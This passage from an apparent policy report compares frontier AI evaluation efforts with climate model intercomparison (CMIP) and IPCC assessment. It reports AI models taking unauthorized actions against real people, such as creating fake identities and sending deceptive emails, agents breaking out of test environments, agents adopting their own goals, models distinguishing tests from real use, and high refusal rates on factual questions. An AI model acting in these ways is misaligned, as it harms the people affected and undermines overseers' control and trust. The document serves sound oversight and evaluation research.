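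4. **Public data and computing.** Free computer time helped start AMIP, and AIMIP's entrants all depended on ERA5. Frontier developers have plenty of computing, so this would mainly help smaller ones. Governments do have one resource that the large companies lack, which is secret knowledge about weapons, and they could offer tests based on it to developers that take part.
5. **Publication venues.** In the journal discussion of the paper by Henn and colleagues, the editor refused to proceed until the entrants had put their code in permanent archives. All of them complied within about a month, including Google and NVIDIA. But they wanted the paper published, and some of the code was already public. Frontier developers announce their models in system cards, which they publish themselves, so no editor can turn them down.

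## Existing joint evaluations of frontier AI, measured against CMIP

Developers already take part in several partial shared evaluations, though the rewards for joining one may be weak. Companies have tested each other's models, government institutes have run joint exercises, and independent groups publish comparisons of the leading models whether or not the developers like the results.

### Rivals testing each other

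OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to behaving like modeling centers in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards it normally puts around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings that August.

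On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better.

When models refuse some questions, their ranking can depend on who picks the measure. Suppose a cautious model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 25 of the other 30 right, while a bolder one answers all 100 and gets 55 right. The bolder model has 30 more right answers but also 40 more wrong ones, so whether a company prefers it depends on whether the company cares more about getting right answers or avoiding false ones.

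Each company ran its own set of tests on both companies' models, so readers could compare the models within each set. But the two sets were different, and the companies published findings and selected examples rather than every answer. No second round of the same kind seems to have followed.

The industry has put more effort into agreeing on how to work with outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies typically assess first whether a model has a dangerous ability, then whether their safeguards deal with it. Outsiders can help at either stage by confirming a company's claims or supplying expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds advice on designing valid tests and notes that many earlier tests treated models as chatbots. Both documents could improve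 evaluations, but neither commits two companies to running the same evaluation.

### Several testers and one model

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. In 2025 a larger group tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third exercise covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud.

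CMIP compares many models on the same experiments, whereas these exercises have several institutes test one model, so differences in the results come from the institutes. If two institutes scored the same model at 62% and 70%, an 8-point gap between two models tested by different institutes would be weak evidence that the models differ. Institutes need to know the size of this variation before they can pool their results, and the network is well placed to measure it.

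But an exercise with one or two models can't show how rival developers compare. Using open models also avoided the hardest problem, getting developers' cooperation, because an institute can run an open model on its own computers.

### Public grades from hidden questions

AILuminate compares rival chatbots by giving each the same prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and privacy. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that includes Google and Meta, launched it in December 2024. MLCommons keeps half of the roughly 24,000 prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. A panel of AI models judges the answers.

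A chatbot's grade depends on how it compares with a set of reference models. A chatbot with fewer than half as many bad answers as the reference models is "very good", and one with more than three times as many is "poor". To be "excellent", it must give bad answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good", GPT-4o was "good", and no chatbot was "excellent".

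The MLCommons benchmark is the nearest thing to a common experiment with common inputs for rival developers' models. Its original version tested only single chat replies, not agents that work for hours. The public sees the grades but not the answers behind them, so nobody outside can check whether the judging models were right. If MLCommons replaces its reference models with safer ones, a chatbot's grade could drop even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

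### Groups that test everyone

Epoch AI, METR and Artificial Analysis each run their own tests on many developers' public models. Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. METR also uses a single method to estimate how long a task each model can complete.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) shows that a new experiment can reveal differences between models that a benchmark index misses. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

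Each group is consistent in its own work, but the three use different tasks and methods, so a reader can't combine their numbers. The groups also can't buy access to unreleased models.

### Government testing before release

Government institutes do get unreleased models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. In late 2024 it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart, and the two published joint reports. When the American institute ran o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best of the other models tested, a gap small enough to be partly luck.

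The British institute still publishes some results. In July 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks with internet access and with key safeguards switched off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These counts are not a reliable measure of how reckless each model is. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviors, and a fair comparison would also need the number of attempts each model made.

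The American center has more agreements than it used to but publishes less. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The center had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none. The tests take place in classified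 environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

In June, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was expected to keep testing and to share its findings within the government.

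It has continued to publish methods, or help others to do so:

- In July, NIST began a program to test and compare AI models in quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, describes.
- In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the center's new name, CAISSI.
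- In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that the president has ordered agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

If several testers adopt the guide, their uplift studies will be easier to compare, even if the center never publishes a result of its own.

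### The framework that only some companies have seen

The pause in reporting came with a new system for reviewing models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) directed agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

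The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went through it with invited companies the next day, and most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Reviewed models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

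The framework leaves out open models. As Nolan points out, that excludes the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry US officials. Even if the government published all the results, nobody could use them to compare the leading American models with their main Chinese rivals.

Companies that officials didn't brief may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a similar complaint, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Its signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but asked it to release the standards, requirements and structure.

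The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models instead. This would take longer, but the centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

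Attempts to obtain the document have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that a White House spokesperson argued that even unclassified material doesn't have to be broadcast to everyone. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

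The administration has also reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models before Britain's institute does. If developers agree, the British institute will have less time to test models before each release, and joint reports like those of 2024 will be harder to produce.

### Pledges and legal powers

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

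It had no dates until December 3, when officials met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls |
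| January 31, 2027 | aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that the controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase each auditor could interpret differently. Financial auditors can reach comparable opinions about rival companies because the companies follow shared accounting rules. The accord has no equivalent, so six auditors could approve six sets of controls and readers still couldn't tell which company's were better.

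The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum. If that is right, the Forum would be an obvious place to draft a common protocol, although the companies being tested would then be writing it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, has more signatory countries but requires less of them. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not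 sign.

Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission might open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after their agents broke out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so the Commission's powers might not reach models still in testing.

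An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying with it. As with the accord, each company chooses its auditor. Developers must also publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

### How the efforts score

The table marks each effort against CMIP's six components. "Inputs" here means the questions and tools that a model gets.

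| Effort | Common experiments | Common inputs | Common format | Open archive | Analysis by outsiders | Use in assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | Partly: two companies, two sets of tests | Partly: the same within each set | No: two separate reports | No: findings and examples only | Partly: by a rival | Partly: assessors can cite it |
| Institute network | Yes: one plan per exercise | Yes: shared tasks | Partly: agreed for each exercise | No: reports only | Yes: by government testers | Yes: institutes advise governments |
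| British and American institutes | Partly: each can repeat its own tests | Partly: some public tasks, some secret | No: no shared public standard | No: mostly confidential | Yes: by government testers | Yes: governments get the results |
| AILuminate | Yes: one procedure | Yes: the same prompts | Partly: one grading scale | No: grades without answers | Partly: developers belong to the consortium | Partly: assessors can cite the grades |
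| Frontier Model Forum practices | No: advice, not a test | No: no shared questions | No: no shared records | No: nothing to store | Partly: advice on using outsiders | No: no results |
| METR, Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis | Partly: the same within each group | Partly: the same within each group | No: each has its own | Partly: scores and some detailed records | Yes: by independent groups | Partly: assessors can cite them |
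| US framework | Unknown: unpublished | Unknown: unpublished | Unknown: unpublished | No: restricted access | Yes: by officials | Partly: inside the government only |
| US accord | No: each company hires its own auditor | No: none named | No: none named | No: auditors report to the board | Partly: the companies choose the auditors | No: no audits yet |
| Paris Call | No: none named | No: none named | No: none named | No: alerts, not test results | Partly: "where appropriate" | No: no results yet |
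| EU powers | Possible: one regulator can test every provider | Possible: it could reuse its questions | Possible: it could require one | Unknown: depends on what it publishes | Yes: by the regulator | Yes: it can act on the results |

Analysis by outsiders is the most common component, since every effort includes or at least promises it. Only the independent groups have even part of an open archive, and a common format is almost as rare. In CMIP, the archive comes before the analysis, so outsiders can work without anyone's permission. Most outsiders in AI need an invitation, so there are few of them, and the developer usually has a say in who they are.

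The scores also show that no effort combines the strengths of the others. AILuminate uses common questions but tests only public chatbots, while the institutes have access to unreleased models but publish little. The European Commission could in principle combine these strengths, since it can give every provider the same test without being invited.

### Whether developers act on the findings

A well-designed evaluation can still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, is the largest study so far of how developers respond to third-party evaluations. It draws 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

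They then kept the 211 findings that identified a model or developer and described something that could be a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific, proportionate response that the developer had publicly documented and that mentioned the finding. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access would count.

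They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They could document some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

This doesn't prove that developers ignored 86% of the warnings, since a company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the problem. But even if half of the 154 findings had led to a silent fix, 77 of the 179 (43%) would still have had no fix. A silent fix also leaves other people unable to tell whether the warning still applies. CMIP handles this better by requiring a center that corrects a dataset to say what was wrong with it.

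The study also covers only published reports, not the American center's unpublished findings, which limits its use in choosing between open and confidential testing. Developers may take a private warning from a government more seriously than a public one from a university, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

Belfer's researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that developers would respond more consistently with formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. CMIP offers little help in designing such procedures because its organizers never ask a center to fix its model.

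### Confidential tests or open ones

A strong argument for confidential testing is that it gives evaluators deeper access, because a developer will let a government see an unreleased model with its safeguards off but won't put the same material in a public archive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and argues for placing assessors inside companies, because most outside evaluators have had no access to the live internal systems where some of the risks arise. An open protocol that needed every developer's agreement might include only what the most reluctant developer would allow.

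METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used confidential access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of this speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which no public benchmark could have shown.

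In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and they can't compare Anthropic's pace with OpenAI's or Google's unless METR or someone else gets similar data from those companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the general problem that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

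Confidential testing isn't always deep, either. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get little access and time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes much of this to developers' control over what outsiders test, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. A developer with this control can agree only to tests it expects to pass, and if the results are confidential, nobody will notice which tests are missing.

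The case for depth is convincing for unreleased models and dangerous transcripts, which an open archive couldn't hold. It is much weaker for the rules of a test. The American center could publish how many attempts a model gets, which tools it has and how testers count a success, without publishing any of the questions. Some thresholds might reveal what the NSA considers a serious cyber threat, and those could reasonably stay secret. But that doesn't explain why a developer has to be invited to a meeting to learn what the framework requires.

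## From shared results to international assessment reports

Most governments can't test frontier AI themselves, and they won't see the confidential results that American and British officials collect. They depend on experts to summarize the published evidence. The IPCC does this for climate, drawing partly on CMIP's archive. Two international groups now write similar reports on AI, but they have no comparable archive.

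### How a simulation becomes a line in an IPCC summary

In its sixth assessment, the IPCC estimated that people had warmed the planet by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. CMIP output reached that line of the report in five stages:

1. Archive. For one of CMIP6's optional MIPs, modeling centers repeated the historical run with only some of the forcings, such as greenhouse gases alone, or volcanoes and sunlight alone. They published the output.
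2. Paper. Nathan Gillett, a Canadian government scientist, and colleagues compared those runs with observed temperatures and put human-caused warming at 0.9 to 1.3°C. Their paper came out in January 2021, the last month in which a journal could accept a paper for the report to cite.
3. Chapter. The authors of the chapter on human influence weighed this paper against studies that used other methods, and agreed on a single range.
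4. Review. Experts commented on a first draft, experts and governments on a second, and governments on the final draft of the summary. The physical science report had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments, each of which the authors had to answer.
5. Approval. In the summer of 2021, government delegates spent two weeks online approving the summary line by line. Every line needed consensus, and the scientists could refuse wording that the chapters didn't support.

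Gillett's team used a method called fingerprinting. In simplified form, it fits the observed temperatures to the simulated ones:

observed change = β₁ × (simulated human effect) + β₂ × (simulated natural effect) + random variation

The method finds the values of β that best fit the measured temperatures. Suppose one model simulates 1.4°C of human-caused warming and the best fit for β₁ is 0.8. The estimate is then 1.4 × 0.8, or 1.12°C. A cooler model that simulates 0.9°C might need a β₁ of 1.2, which gives 1.08°C. The models supply the pattern of warming in space and time, and their control runs show how large random variation can be. The measured temperatures largely determine the amount of warming, so models that warmed too much biased the estimate less than they would have biased a simple average.

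Other evidence didn't depend on fingerprinting. One study the chapter considered used a very simple climate model instead of CMIP's large ones. The summary also shows a separate estimate based on how strongly each gas and pollutant affects Earth's energy balance, although some of its inputs also came from CMIP6. Scientists would probably have reached the same finding without CMIP, but with less detail about how much warming greenhouse gases caused and how much aerosols offset.

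The same people work at several stages. Gillett led the chapter with Veronika Eyring, who had chaired the CMIP Panel. They knew the simulations very well, but they were also assessing work they had helped to produce. Outside reviewers and agreement between methods are the main protections against bias.

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it can also remove information. In 2014, governments approving the summary of another IPCC report removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report.

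### Research or service

The IPCC gets comparable simulations from CMIP, and in return its reports give modeling centers a reason to take part and a deadline, which also changes what they work on. Dunne and colleagues list at least four uses for the same protocols: comparing models, answering scientific questions, exploring possible futures to help people plan, and informing policy. These uses can conflict. For example, a researcher studying why a model's clouds are wrong may need an unusual experiment on an unfinished version, while a city planning a sea wall needs a stable model and the same scenarios its neighbors use.

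The influence of policy is clearest in the future scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2026) describes several rounds of discussion with researchers and user groups. The medium scenarios start from current policy, and the low ones match international climate agreements. These choices reflect what governments want to know, which isn't always what would teach scientists most about the climate.

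In 2023 the climate scientists Christian Jakob, Andrew Gettelman and Andrew Pitman argued that climate modeling should become operational, like weather forecasting. Stevens made a related argument in 2024. A permanent body with its own staff and budget would produce routine projections on a fixed schedule, and research centers could go back to studying why models differ.

Dunne and colleagues don't reject the idea, but until somebody builds the infrastructure for it, CMIP7 has to serve both purposes. They add that organizations outside research could take over some of its experiments in later phases.

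Handing the scenarios over to a permanent operational service would free little computing, because they make up a small share of the simulated years. Modeling centers would benefit more from no longer having to meet the deadline. But the service might run only a few models, and governments would then learn less about how far reasonable models disagree. The case for a permanent service is therefore strongest if many centers still run the scenarios occasionally to check its results.

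In AI, by contrast, government institutes already test new models as a continuing service, but no research intercomparison supplies them with shared methods or results.

### Two reports and a call for a framework

The closest AI counterpart to an IPCC report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). The countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for the series. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary by BISI, a British research institute. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The contributing experts had full discretion over the content. In the series' *Second Key Update* (2025), the advisers gave only technical feedback.

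The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN panel"), in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to Minkara of the UN's Washington information center, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations but serve as individuals. Bengio also chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Governments chose the members but don't approve the text. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a press release from the panel (2026), states that the panel's findings aren't subject to UN review either.

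The resolution that created the panel limits it to non-military matters. That leaves a gap, because much government testing of frontier models concerns weapons and hacking.

On November 23, 2026, at the end of a summit that Barbados hosted with the UN, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models among the framework's elements. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

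| | Mandate | Authors | Schedule | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | assess climate research | scientists, mostly unpaid | a full set of reports every five to eight years | approve each summary line by line |
| International AI Safety Report | assess evidence on general-purpose AI | over 100 experts | January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between | nominate advisers |
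| UN panel | assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside military use | 40 appointed experts | yearly, plus briefs on particular subjects | appoint the members |
| Guterres' framework | none yet | UN member states, if they agree to write it | within a year of the call | would negotiate all of it |

The one-year target is less firm than Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) suggests. Xinhua reports that Guterres urged countries to develop the framework within a year, but in the words allAfrica quotes, he asks them only to "begin discussions". He also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a stronger incentive at the summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. He said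 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had already signed the Paris Call.

### The evaluations behind the reports

Both groups of experts describe the same weakness in their evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes in its first report that safety evaluations are "designed largely by the companies being evaluated". Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Citing the International AI Safety Report, the panel warns that without standardized independent assessment, confidence in AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

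Two reports with the same chair, one of which cites the other, aren't independent confirmations. A government that counted them separately would repeat the mistake of giving two related climate models full weight each.

Comparable evidence does exist for general ability. The UN panel reports that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures come from public leaderboards that give different models the same questions.

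The evidence on danger is much harder to compare. The UN panel writes that leading developers have restricted models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, and that nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. It supports these two statements with six references, all to documents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These documents are reasonable sources for the companies' policies, but they don't show whether a model that one company restricts would also exceed another company's threshold.

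Bengio and colleagues face the same problem with biological weapons. They report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. How much uncertainty that leaves depends on the size of the test. If a developer asked 10 novices to complete a harmless substitute task with a model's help, and the true success rate were 26%, all of them would still fail about one time in 20. If 100 novices all failed, the corresponding success rate would be only 3%. The developer could say after either test that it hadn't ruled out the danger, but the larger test would leave a much smaller range of plausible success rates.

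A common protocol would have strengthened some of the two reports' claims much more than others:

| Claim | Current evidence | What a common protocol would add |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could not rule out help with biological weapons | each developer's own tests | a lot: the same task, number of people and threshold |
| Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use | studies of particular models | a fair amount: the same scenarios for every model |
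| Safeguards are weaker in some languages | separate studies of different languages | a lot: matching prompts in each language |
| Scores before release don't reliably predict real-world results | comparisons of tests with practice | little, unless developers also share records of use |
| Models have improved quickly on hard benchmarks | public leaderboards | little, because the questions are already the same |
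| The overall effect on jobs is unclear | economic studies | nothing |

The claim about languages may be the easiest place to start. The UN panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Native speakers can write good tests in their own languages, while developers would struggle to do so for a thousand languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice about the panel's November brief, explains that such tests let countries check how models perform in their own languages and conditions. If each country followed one design and published its results in one format, many governments could contribute something the leading developers lack. They would not need their own frontier model to take part, whereas CMIP participants need a climate model.

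### Can a consensus report keep up?

Critics can fairly object that careful international reports are too slow for AI. CMIP6's design came out in 2016, and the IPCC report that used its results followed in 2021. The UN panel itself describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late.

The AI reports are written much faster, partly because governments don't negotiate the wording. The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, with one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It asked members to agree broadly, not to endorse every point. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

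Even so, a yearly report goes out of date quickly. In July the panel cited research finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year. By November METR had measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months, faster than the range the panel cited.

Shorter updates give readers new material sooner. The International AI Safety Report published its first update in October 2025, less than nine months after its first edition, and its second that November. At the same growth rates, nine months brings growth by a factor of about two and a half to five. The November update covered only technical safeguards and risk management, which made it quicker to write than a full edition but left out other subjects.

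The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident is a better test of speed. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers events between May and July 2026, and the panel published it on September 21, less than three months after they ended. The panel released an unedited version first and promised to keep earlier versions available as it made changes. The International AI Safety Report's February edition came out too early to cover the incident.

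But the panel could write the brief quickly because others had already gathered the evidence. The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, and wider research. It warns that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, but the outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI had excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. For evidence on that question, the panel would have needed earlier versions of the model or comparable tests of other developers' agents, not more time for writing or review. It had no archive where it could look for either.
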